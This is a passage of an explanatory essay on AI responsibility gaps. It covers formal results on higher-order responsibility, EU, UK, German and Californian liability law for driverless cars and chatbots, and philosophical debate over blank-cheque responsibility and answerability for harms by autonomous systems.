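Having people decide in turn does not always ensure that a rule can name someone responsible. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse, neither could have guaranteed clemency alone, whichever decided first.

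Jiang and Naumov also give an example that shows how far this kind of responsibility is from blame. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind. In their model, the uncle is responsible because he could have avoided the collision by driving on. The lorry driver is not responsible, because the driver could not have avoided it once the uncle braked. Most people would ask whether the lorry driver was to blame for following so closely.

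### Responsibility for the gap itself

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) explores the idea that when nobody is responsible for a harm, somebody may be responsible for the fact that nobody is. Suppose two factories, A and B, each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg in the river is enough to kill the fish. A decides first, and B sees what A does. If both dump their pollutant, B isn't counterfactually responsible, because the fish would have died anyway. A isn't either, because B could have killed the fish even if A had dumped nothing.

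But if A had held back, B could have saved the fish, and would have been responsible for killing them. A could therefore have guaranteed that there was no gap. Jiang and Naumov call A *second-order responsible* for the death of the fish. If nobody is second-order responsible either, someone may be third-order responsible for the second-order gap, and so on.

They prove that when n agents each act once, in a fixed sequence, someone is always responsible for a harm at some order up to n, provided that some combination of their actions would have avoided it. The proof works backwards from such a combination. If only the last agent departs from it, she is responsible in the ordinary way, because she could have avoided the harm by sticking to it. If the agent before her is the first to depart, he could have guaranteed, by sticking to it, that either there was no harm or the last agent was responsible.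 So if nobody has ordinary responsibility, he has second-order responsibility. The same reasoning continues back to the first agent.

Now suppose the three testers have their chance to object one after another, and all of them stay silent. If the second tester had objected, the third could have stopped the launch, and would have been responsible if she hadn't. The second tester is therefore second-order responsible, and similar reasoning applies to the first. The third tester is not responsible at any order, because by her turn, her objection could no longer have stopped the launch.

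This closes the gap, but it gives an odd account of what went wrong. Factory A's main offence was surely poisoning the fish, and leaving nobody to blame for it was minor by comparison. Under Braham and van Hees's test, A is directly responsible for the fish dying, since dumping 20 kg was enough to kill them and A could have held back. Higher-order responsibility seems more natural when someone's job is to assign tasks. If nobody reviews a paper submitted to a conference because the chair never assigned a reviewer, the chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is responsible.

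### How hard is it to check for gaps?

Even if a procedure without gaps exists, it may be hard to recognise. To check one in which people act in turn, we have to ask whether, *for every* combination of choices that leads to harm, *there is* someone who had an option that would have prevented it *for every* choice that later people could make. Computer scientists classify such problems by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate:

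| What we want to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| At most one person is responsible for any harm (no diffusion) | Π₂-complete |
| At least one person is responsible for any harm (no gap) | Π₃-complete |
| Exactly one person is responsible for any harm | Π₂-complete |
| Someone is responsible at some order up to d | Π₂d₊₁-complete |

The number after Π counts the alternating blocks, starting with "for every". "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any problem of that form. Each further order of responsibility adds two blocks. Surprisingly, checking for gaps and diffusion together is easier than checking for gaps alone. Unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect, no method can solve any of these problems quickly in every case.

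These results concern the worst case for procedures written as compact formulas. Three testers who can each object or stay silent have only eight combinations of choices, which anyone can check by hand. With thirty people or AI agents, there are more than a billion. A company that lets many agents pass work to one another may therefore be unable to verify that someone will always be responsible in this sense. A rule that names the deployer avoids this problem because it identifies the bearer without an analysis of the procedure.

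### Rules that change who has control

A rule can change who has control over a harm, which the discussion of the conflict between coverage and control treated as fixed. In *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, Shi and Naumov (2025) imagine three factories that must each dump waste into a river once every three days. The fish survive unless all three dump on the same day. Without a law, no factory can be sure of saving the fish, so if they die there is a responsibility gap.

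Now suppose the law bans only factory A from dumping, and only on day one. If all three dump on day one, A has broken the law and is responsible. If they all dump on day two or three, B and C are responsible, because either could have dumped on day one and relied on A not to. This one ban closes the gap and still leaves the factories free to negotiate. Finding the least restrictive law that does this is NP-hard in general, but a fast method can find a law that closes the gap with at most k times the minimum number of bans, where k is the number of agents.

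The company could do something similar by requiring one tester to report every fault she finds. If she reports one, either of her colleagues can stop the launch by objecting too, so they gain control over it. If she stays silent, she breaks the rule. Holding her responsible for the launch still relaxes the control condition, because she couldn't have stopped it alone, but she did control whether she followed the rule.

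Imputation is most attractive here, because the duty exists before the harm and people know what they must do. It is less useful for the taxi's swerve, because the company had already met every standard. The city could require more testing, which might prevent some accidents, but however high the standard, a system that learns may still do something that no test revealed.

### Which rule leaves the gap?

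Whether there is a gap depends on the conditions we put into the rule. Here are four possible conditions, applied to three of the cases above and treating the taxi company as a single agent:

| Who is responsible? | Silent testers | Missed meeting | Taxi's swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who could have foreseen and prevented this particular harm alone | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Anyone who could have guaranteed alone that it didn't happen | None of the testers | Nobody | The company, by not running taxis |
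| Anyone who contributed and had a reasonable option less likely to contribute | All three | Nobody | The company, if not running taxis was a reasonable option |
| The deployer | The company | Does not apply | The company |

So "there is a responsibility gap" is incomplete until we know which rule the speaker has in mind. A defender of the imputation reply can't infer that gaps are harmless from the fact that we can always choose another rule. Whether an act is illegal also depends on a body of rules, but illegality isn't an illusion. Sparrow could accept the definition of a gap as an empty R(h) and say that the correct moral rule includes a control condition. He could then say that a gap under that rule is a real moral problem, whatever other rules a legislature might adopt.

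*When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* argues that when a theory of responsibility conflicts with our intuitions, we can either change the theory, for example by altering the control condition, or keep it and accept that the intuition is wrong. The existence of a gap doesn't by itself show that anyone should fill it.

The formal results can't settle this choice, but they show the consequences of each condition. Strict individual control means that none of the silent testers is responsible, and full coverage sometimes means naming someone who could not have prevented the harm. Matthias and Sparrow think naming such a person is unjust, at least when "responsible" means blameworthy. A defender of the deployer rule has to show that it is fair, or that the rule assigns something other than blame.

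## How does the law assign harm by machines when nobody is at fault?

Germany's Road Traffic Act already contains a rule much like Rule 1. The keeper of a motor vehicle, roughly the person or company that runs it at their own expense, must compensate anyone the vehicle injures while in operation. The main excuse is force majeure, an outside event such as a landslide. A fault in the car does not excuse the keeper. If the driverless taxi had hit the pedestrian in Munich, the company would have to pay, even if nobody could have foreseen the swerve.

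This is strict liability, which does not depend on proof of fault. Vicarious liability is liability for what someone else did, such as an employer's for an employee's acts. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases a company may pay although its managers did nothing wrong, but they require the victim to prove different things:

| Basis of the claim | What the pedestrian must prove |
|---|---|
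| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused her injury |
| Vicarious liability | An employee wronged her in the course of the job |
| Strict liability for a vehicle | The taxi injured her while in operation |
| Strict liability for a product | The taxi was defective, and the defect caused her injury |

Under ordinary vicarious liability in English law, a bakery must pay for harm its van driver carelessly causes, however well it chose and trained him. But the bakery is liable only if the driver did something wrong. No employee of the taxi company was careless, so the pedestrian cannot recover compensation from the company on this basis.

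### Vicarious liability for a machine

In *Vicarious liability*, Glavaničová and Pascucci (2022) propose adapting this kind of liability to AI. They focus on machines with design defects, where it seems fitting for someone to bear the legal consequences but no one seems to be the right person to bear them. They would make the manufacturer vicariously liable. They offer a narrow version that fits easily into existing law and a broader one that covers more cases but would require legal changes.

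The taxi case seems to need something like the broader version, because there is no human wrongdoer for whom the company could be liable. Someone then has to decide what counts as a wrong by a machine. One possible test is whether a human driver who made the same swerve would have been careless. If so, the company pays as though that driver had worked for it. If the car swerved to avoid a cyclist, and a careful driver would have done the same, the pedestrian's claim fails, though she would still win under Rule 1.

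This test is attractive where a machine takes over a job people used to do, which is the situation *Employer's Vicarious Liability for Damage Caused by an AI Worker* (2025) examines. It would be odd if a taxi firm could escape liability for bad driving by replacing its drivers with software that drives just as badly.

In a companion paper, *Making Sense of Vicarious Responsibility*, Vacek and Pascucci (2022) consider what could justify holding one party responsible for what another did. (Vacek is Glavaničová's later name.) They stress that the liable party voluntarily entered a relation with whoever contributed to the harm. This explains why the taxi company is a better candidate for liability than the murderer's cousins in Kelsen's example, since the company chose to run taxis and the cousins did not choose their relative. However, their analysis concerns relations between "normative parties",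 which presumably means parties that can have duties and rights, and a taxi is not one. The company's choice to use the car may justify making the company pay, but then it is not clear that the argument needs the car's "wrong".

### Defective products in the EU

Product liability does not require a wrongdoer. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024; Directive 2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software as a product. This includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud.

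The Directive makes the manufacturer liable, and its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A company that writes the software for its own taxis therefore can't avoid liability on the grounds that it never sold any. If it had merely bought finished cars from another firm, the pedestrian would normally have to claim from that firm. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, from the firm that handled the warehousing and dispatch. Even a shop can become liable if it doesn't name a responsible business within a month of her asking. These provisions are a practical version of the fallback needed for a rule under which somebody is always responsible.

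The pedestrian must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Since the test concerns the car and not its maker's conduct, a company that met every safety standard may still have put a defective car on the road. Compliance with the law is a defence only if the legal requirements caused the defect.

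One bad swerve may not make a car defective. A fleet of driverless cars might injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still injure someone, and the public is probably not entitled to expect perfection. The Directive sets no acceptable accident rate for these cars, and a car isn't defective merely because a competitor's is safer, so a court would have to decide how good the driving should have been.

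The European Parliament and Council require courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. They add in a recital that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. A recital is an explanatory passage that guides courts but does not bind them as an article does. The lawmakers thus treat unpredictability as a risk that the manufacturer chose to build in, whereas Matthias saw it as a reason to excuse the manufacturer.

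### Proving a defect in a neural network

A pedestrian can't inspect a neural network, so the Directive makes proof easier. If she presents a plausible claim and the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, such as the car's logs, the court must presume that the car was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the car broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary use. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. A taxi that swerves onto an empty pavement for no reason might count as an obvious malfunction, but one that swerves in heavy traffic probably wouldn't.

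She can also ask for a presumption if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. She then needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury. The recitals list machine learning as an example of such complexity, and she doesn't have to explain how the system works to show that proof is too difficult. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

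Even if she proves a defect, the company has a defence rather like the epistemic condition. It escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the car was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so it is not enough that the company's own tests never showed the manoeuvre. Whether the defence succeeds depends largely on how a court describes the defect. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that "this car will swerve at a pedestrian beside a parked van", but any specialist would have suspected that "this software sometimes swerves dangerously in unfamiliar situations". Matthias's argument depends on the same choice between a particular event and a general kind of harm. Member states may remove the defence for particular categories of products if doing so is proportionate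 and serves the public interest.

A manufacturer can normally also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. The Directive withdraws this defence when the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, including updates and machine-learning algorithms. "Control" here includes the ability to supply software updates, so a company can be in control of a taxi whose next manoeuvre it can't predict. Who pays therefore doesn't depend on Matthias's more demanding idea of control, though the Directive doesn't refute that idea.

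### Which harms the Directive leaves out

The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, invasions of privacy or discrimination, though victims may have claims under other laws. The pedestrian's broken leg qualifies, as would the child's injuries in Matthias's robot dog example. The executive who missed a meeting because of a learning lift could not claim under the Directive, nor could a European police force that received a false tip like the one in Philadelphia.

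Financial losses may become more common as people let AI agents spend their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses an AI agent causes. The Directive makes a business that sells an agent under its own brand liable without fault for injuries, but not for these financial losses.

Where the Directive does apply, a company can't contract out of its liability to the victim, and national law can't cap the amount. So Sætra's "limited liability machine", which would pay only what its own fund contained, could not limit the claim of a pedestrian injured by a defective taxi. If the liable company is bankrupt, the Directive allows but does not require member states to compensate victims through a special scheme.

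The new regime applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved this date forward by one day. The old rules still cover earlier products. However, if a car's continuous learning changes it substantially, the law treats it as a new product from that moment, so a taxi that entered service in November could later come under the new rules.

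A directive must also become national law before a victim can rely on it against a private company. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Germany promulgated its new act on 27 October, while Austria still had no government bill on 4 December, five days before the deadline. The same swerve might therefore give rise to different product claims in Munich and Salzburg for a few weeks or months, a practical consequence of Kelsen's point that imputation depends on an act of lawmaking.

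### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that do depend on fault. It would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality and allowed courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal's history, *AI liability directive*. The Commission announced in its work programme for 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and the formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reported.

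The proposal would have done little to help the pedestrian, because the presumption was meant to connect somebody's fault with what the AI system did, and nobody was at fault in her case. Its loss matters more to a job applicant rejected because of her sex by a badly tested hiring program. She may be fairly sure that somebody was careless but unable to show how the carelessness led to her rejection. Her problem is closer to what Veluwenkamp calls an epistemic gap than to a gap in blameworthiness. In 2020, the European Parliament had called for a rule much more like Rule 1, which would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable.

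The argument over the withdrawal continues. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the rules to cover testing and development too, which would include incidents like the false tip in Philadelphia. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the act mainly sets duties for companies and penalties for breaking them, and doesn't give an injured person a right to damages.

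### Who is the driver in Britain?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a responsible company to be identified before any accident happens. Each vehicle that the government authorises to drive itself must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is generally responsible for keeping the vehicle driving safely and legally. In Hart's terms, this is role responsibility. The entity might be the manufacturer or the software developer, but it must have enough money and a good reputation.

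If someone sits in the driver's seat while the car drives itself, the Act calls her the "user-in-charge" and protects her from prosecution for how it drives. She can lose this protection if the car signals her to take over and she fails to do so in the time allowed, and she must still make sure the car is insured. A taxi with nobody at the wheel has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator must oversee the journey and respond to problems. The taxi company could be both the operator and the self-driving entity.

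The Act also defines what counts as a wrong by a machine. A car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would have been an offence had a human been in control. The car is not prosecuted, but the regulator can act against the company behind it. The swerve might well be such an infraction, and the regulator could then act against the company without anyone deciding that one of its employees drove badly.

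The pedestrian's compensation comes from an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim, and may then try to recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. The pedestrian must prove that the taxi caused the accident, but not that it was defective or that anyone was careless. Her own carelessness can reduce the payment.

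These rules do not cover a car that only assists a human driver, who remains responsible in the ordinary way. They also apply only to road vehicles, so a victim of the robot dog couldn't rely on them. In June 2025 the government announced that pilot services could begin in spring 2026 and that it aimed to implement the full 2024 Act in the second half of 2027.

### One excuse fewer in California

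Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, a company sued over an AI system it developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused" the harm. A legislative analysis of *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which added the section, gave the example of a system that misdiagnoses a patient. The defendant might argue that it was not responsible because the system acted independently.

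The statute closely fits Hart's idea of defeasibility, since it removes one excuse and leaves the rest of the law of responsibility in place. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The statute does not make anyone responsible or create a new claim. Under the existing rule, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it, people are responsible for their wilful acts and for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care. A plaintiff still has to show that the defendant breached the duty of ordinary care, or find another basis for her claim.

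The new section also expressly allows evidence about causation and foreseeability. In the taxi case, the company may not argue that the car did it, but it may still argue that nobody could have foreseen that the car would do it, which is the excuse that the responsibility gap argument relies on. If the pedestrian sues for negligence, she will probably lose, as she would have in 2025.

She would do better to claim that the taxi was a defective product, since California's courts have held manufacturers strictly liable for defects since the 1960s. In American law, a manufacturer is generally liable for a manufacturing defect, a departure from the intended design, even if it was careful. But courts often decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its benefits, which again raises the question of reasonableness. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that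 there is a compelling case for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. If the taxi swerved because of a gap in its software's training data, the pedestrian might then not have to argue about whether the design was reasonable. Herbosch thinks the law needs refinements of this kind for AI agents, not a fundamental overhaul.

### An airline and its chatbot

Before California banned the defence, Air Canada had tried something close to it. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on the airline's website told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. But the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and it refused Moffatt a refund. Moffatt took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small disputes.

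In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

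The Air Canada decision rested on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relied. Torys' *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?* also mentions this claim as a possibility for AI products. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Because it found the airline at fault, it did not need to impute responsibility without fault. The decision is therefore narrower than people often suggest when they cite it as proof that companies are responsible for whatever their AI systems do.

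An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence against the same claim, although a customer could perhaps sue for breach of contract instead. The decision also doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't give the pedestrian a claim, because she didn't rely on any statement. It does, however, compensate for a kind of financial loss that the EU Directive doesn't cover.

### Punishment and guilt

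Criminal law leaves much less room for responsibility without fault. In Germany, the principle that there can be no punishment without guilt has constitutional rank. The Federal Constitutional Court derives it from human dignity and the rule of law, and held in its 2009 judgment on the Treaty of Lisbon that not even a constitutional amendment can remove it. Even if Parliament makes a taxi company pay for every injury, it can't send the company's chief engineer to prison for one she couldn't have avoided.

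The guilt principle is compatible with Kelsen's view that all legal responsibility is imputed, because the principle is itself a norm, one that limits what other norms may contain. But it also means that lawmakers aren't free to close any gap they like. In Germany, the principle is a higher rule that prevents them from closing this one.

The obvious charge in the taxi case would be negligently causing bodily harm. Under German law, this requires that the accused breached a duty of care and could have foreseen and avoided the result. In *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016), which compares German and American law, Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend point out that a learning machine's unpredictability can count against the defendant. If the people who put a self-driving car on the road know that it may behave in unexpected ways, they can hardly say that harm was unforeseeable.

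On its own, this would make almost everyone who deploys such a car a potential criminal. Gless, Silverman and Weigend therefore propose limiting criminal liability to people who fail to take reasonable measures to control the risks. The criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf reaches a similar result with the German concept of permissible risk. Car makers know that some people will die in accidents involving their cars, but nobody prosecutes them for this alone, because society accepts the risk in return for the benefits of driving.

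This argument leads to the same verdict as Matthias's, but for a different reason. On the German view, the makers can foresee enough of the danger, but they are protected because they took proper care. The company's engineers had met every standard, so none would be guilty. The answer could change if the standards turned out to be far too low, or if an engineer had ignored warnings of a dangerous fault.

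A fatal accident in Arizona shows how prosecutors look for a person at fault. In 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who was supposed to be watching the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. If nobody had been in the driver's seat, prosecutors would have had no safety driver to charge.

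Other countries allow some punishment without proof of fault, mostly fines for minor or regulatory offences. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after rats contaminated food in one of the company's warehouses. The prosecution did not have to prove that he had meant to break the law or had known of the particular violation, and he paid a fine of 250 dollars. But the court accepted that an executive who had been powerless to prevent the violation would have a defence, so a form of the control condition still applied. In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada went further and held that the state may not make imprisonment a penalty for an offence that allows no defence of due care.

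Legal practice therefore supports the imputation reply much more on compensation than on punishment. One reason is that someone has to bear the pedestrian's medical bills and lost wages whatever the court decides. If the company doesn't pay, she, her insurer or the public will. A prison sentence for the chief engineer would be a new harm, and sparing the engineer would not shift that harm to anyone else. Punishment may also serve to condemn a wrong, but that purpose makes even less sense when there was no wrong. In Munich, the company would have to pay for the pedestrian's broken leg, while the prosecutor would probably close the file.

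## Is it fair to impute harm to someone who could not have prevented it?

Sparrow thinks it is unfair to hold an officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, because she did not control its decision. Anyone who defends a rule of imputation has to answer this objection, since such a rule may be designed to hold people responsible for things they did not control.

He objects that the officer may lose her money, rank or liberty over an attack she could not prevent, and that if she loses them as a punishment, other people are treating her as a wrongdoer when she isn't one. If she agreed to the arrangement beforehand, she has much less reason to complain about the loss, but her agreement doesn't make her a wrongdoer.

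### Signing a blank cheque

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, answer Sparrow by appealing to consent. They agree with him about the programmers and the robot, but think he overlooked someone of high standing, such as a general or a president, who could agree in advance to take the blame for whatever the robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility, because the signer doesn't know how much she will have to answer for. She would have to accept it to hold the office, and would get the prestige of the office in return.

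They call the link between the commander and the robot noncausal imputation. It resembles the link between the word "chair" and chairs, which people created by agreement, so nobody could discover it by examining the furniture. They admit that scapegoating works in the same way, since a community can blame someone whether or not she had anything to do with the harm. They want to remove the arbitrariness, and they think the same mechanism becomes fair if an informed person freely agrees to it. If someone forces her to sign, she isn't liable, and the person who forced her arguably is.

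Champagne and Tonkens compare the commander to a ship's captain, who accepts responsibility for her officers' conduct when she takes the post, and to a volunteer in medical research, who takes on some responsibility by consenting. They do not endorse autonomous weapons. They say nobody should deploy the robots if nobody is willing to accept responsibility for them, and they suggest asking serving officers whether they would.

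In the medical comparison, a volunteer who suffers a side effect she was warned about may have no complaint against the doctors, but she doesn't deserve the side effect. In "Do We Believe in Penal Substitution?" (1997), the philosopher David Lewis pointed out that we let a friend pay an offender's fine, although we would never let the friend serve his prison sentence. The friend's consent could be equally free and informed in both cases. So it is doubtful that consent can transfer a punishment, even though it can transfer a debt. Champagne and Tonkens write that punishment should go "only to those that deserve it". Their argument therefore requires that the commander deserve punishment because she signed, and they don't show that she does.

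### Can anyone make herself blameworthy?

Kiener argues that the commander's signature makes no difference to whether she is to blame. If she did something wrong, such as sending a barely tested weapon into a crowded town, she deserves blame whether or not she signed anything. If she did nothing wrong, blaming her is inappropriate even if she signed.

Kiener argues that the blamer is responding to a fault on each of the main theories of blame, whether blaming someone means judging her conduct, resenting her, or changing one's relationship with her because of what she did. Nobody becomes worthy of hatred by declaring that she is, and he thinks nobody becomes worthy of blame that way either. He says the same of criminal punishment, because a conviction condemns the offender.

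A defender of the blank cheque could appeal to strict criminal liability, but Kiener finds this inappropriate for war crimes. Strict liability offences usually carry little stigma, and the burden normally falls on those who profit from a dangerous activity. A commander convicted because a robot shot surrendering soldiers would carry a terrible stigma, and she isn't the robot's main beneficiary.

Her consent might make up for some of this, because it gives her a say. But under Champagne and Tonkens's plan, she has to decide when she takes the post, before she can foresee which harms she is accepting responsibility for. Kiener argues that if the army let her decide case by case, she would have a real say, but she might decline, which would reopen the responsibility gap.

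That last step is less convincing. The army could require a signature before each deployment and leave the weapon in its hangar if nobody signs. The commander would then have a choice each time, and no weapon would operate unless somebody had accepted responsibility for it. She might still be under pressure, since an officer who refuses too often may lose her command. But Kiener's argument about blame still stands, even if she signs before every deployment.

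None of this counts against a promise to pay. The taxi company's owner could guarantee compensation to anyone her cars injure, as insurers do.

### Taking answerability

Kiener proposes instead that people can make themselves answerable for a harm by communicating that they hereby do so. They take on an obligation to explain the harm, and often also obligations to apologise, to ask how the victims are doing, and to take precautions against a repetition. Philosophers call the ability to change obligations in this way a normative power. People also exercise normative powers when they make promises or give consent.

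He models his argument on David Owens's account of promising. When Ann promises Ben a lift, Ben gains control over what Ann is obliged to do, because he can hold her to the promise or release her from it. Owens thinks people have an interest in this kind of control, and that the power to promise exists because it serves that interest. Ann benefits too, since she can give Ben something he wants.

Kiener argues that people harmed by an AI system have a similar interest. They want an explanation, but they also want somebody to owe them one, and they want to decide whether to insist on it. If there is a responsibility gap, nobody owes them an explanation until someone takes on that obligation. So if Owens is right about promises, there is just as good a reason to recognise a power to take answerability.

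Suppose the taxi company's head of safety visits the pedestrian in hospital and says she will answer for the accident. Her promise makes the visit more than a courtesy, though it isn't a confession. She now owes the pedestrian an account of what the investigation finds, and the pedestrian can complain if she hasn't called in three months.

This deals with both parts of Sparrow's complaint. The head of safety chose the burden, which is fairly light, and bearing it doesn't imply that she did wrong. She could also take it on after the harm, whereas the commander had to sign beforehand. Kiener holds that only someone involved in developing or using the system can take on this burden. If a stranger on another continent declared herself answerable for the broken leg, the pedestrian would be puzzled and perhaps insulted.

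If answering for a harm is voluntary, the responsibility gap may stay open because nobody volunteers. Kiener replies that people sometimes have a duty to take answerability, especially after severe harm, and that an employer can make it a condition of a job. He thinks a duty to take answerability is easier to justify than a duty to accept punishment.

The declaration may also seem redundant, because a company that put the car on the street arguably already owes the pedestrian an explanation. Kiener answers that it can still make a vague duty specific and give the victim a definite person to talk to. That may be its main use. But the company may choose someone convenient, such as a spokesman who attended one safety meeting and knows nothing about the software. People may also keep quiet because they fear being sued. In English law, the Compensation Act 2006 reduces that fear a little by providing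 that an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence.

### Too many people to ask

In his later paper, Kiener argues that many people are answerable without declaring anything. On his account, a person is answerable if she caused or contributed to the harm and had a duty beforehand to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not at fault.

Kiener takes his main example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Like everyone who drives, he had a duty to guard against hitting people, and he hit someone. Kiener thinks the child's parents may demand an answer from him. The answer can be as short as "I did my best, but I failed, and it was beyond my control". But if the driver shrugged and said the accident had nothing to do with him, most of us would find him callous.

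To explain why, Kiener borrows an idea from John Gardner. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach but can't do it today, the reason doesn't disappear. He should take them tomorrow, or make it up to them some other way. The driver did everything that could reasonably be expected of him, but the outcome he was trying to prevent happened anyway. On Kiener's view, the next best thing he can do is answer to the parents.

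The step from the father to the driver is bigger than it looks, because the driver did what he had reason to do and the father didn't. A father who takes his children to the beach and finds that it is raining has also done what he had reason to do, though a kind father might suggest another trip. Kiener presents the argument as the best explanation of our reaction to the driver, not as a proof, and others explain the case differently. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that the driver is not answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement.

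If Kiener is right, many people are answerable when AI causes harm. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, although one may have a stronger obligation to explain it. Testers, interface designers, regulators and safety consultants may be answerable too. But the designer of a backup system that would have failed, but never switched on, isn't answerable, because she contributed nothing to the crash.

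The pedestrian can't question two hundred people, and it would be arbitrary to pick three of them. Kiener sees this as the real difficulty, and it gives his earlier proposal a new purpose. When one of the two hundred steps forward, she permits the pedestrian to start with her, rather than creating responsibility out of nothing, so singling her out isn't unjust.

In the taxi case, the engineers and testers seem to meet both of Kiener's conditions, so there is no gap in answerability. But the account they owe the pedestrian may not satisfy her. She could hear many truthful accounts from people who did their jobs properly and still not know why the car swerved.

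### Fixing the bearer before the machine moves

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, regard the blank cheque as a form of scapegoating, because it blames whoever holds the highest office. The blank cheque also does not help with the owner of a driverless car, who holds no such office. They propose settling who is responsible before the machine is free to act.

"Responsibility as Normative Imputation and the AI Responsibility Gap" starts from the idea that a right to act without interference comes with a duty to respect the same right in others. Someone who breaks this duty forfeits part of her own right, which is why the state may lock her up. Small children can't recognise the duty or answer for breaking it, so they don't get full freedom of action. The same goes for machines. An autonomous car has no right of its own to drive down a street. It may do so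 only because a user lets it act on her right, for her purposes, and her duties come with that right. On this view, a responsibility gap appears only if we forget that the machine was never entitled to act by itself.

If the manufacturer was careless, the manufacturer is responsible and there is no responsibility gap. Otherwise the user, who may be a person, a company or a state, is responsible, but only in a restricted sense. This applies to both cars and weapons. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke compare the user to someone who helps an old man lift a piece of furniture into his car and later learns that the man was stealing it. The helper isn't responsible in the way the thief is, but he has to answer for what he chose to do.

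This comparison supports only a weaker kind of responsibility than the one Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke set out to establish. They want to find someone who is blameworthy or punishable, which they consider the most urgent sense of responsibility, but hardly anyone would punish the helper. He owes the owner an explanation, and perhaps some effort to get the furniture back, which is much closer to Kiener's answerability. The theory of forfeited rights has the same problem, because people forfeit rights by wronging someone, and in the hard cases the user has wronged nobody.

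It is also unclear who the user is. A passenger who takes the taxi to the airport uses it for her own purposes, just as the company does, but it would be absurd to hold her responsible for the swerve. There must be a further reason to hold the company responsible, and the obvious one is that it decides whether the cars run at all.

Still, it matters that someone accepts the duty to pay before an accident happens. A city can keep every driverless car off its streets until somebody has accepted the duty to pay for its accidents. The company then knows the terms and can decide to run ordinary taxis instead. H. L. A. Hart thought that punishment is fair only if the offender had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law. The taxi company had no fair opportunity to prevent this particular swerve, but it could have avoided liability for swerves, and that seems to be enough to make it fair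 to impose a debt, as opposed to a punishment.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would not put it this way, because they deny that knowing about a risk makes anyone responsible for the result. They point out that a tourist knows she might be mugged on holiday but isn't responsible if she is. But the taxi company, unlike the tourist, puts other people at risk, and in its case there is no one like the mugger to blame.

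### People who could not refuse

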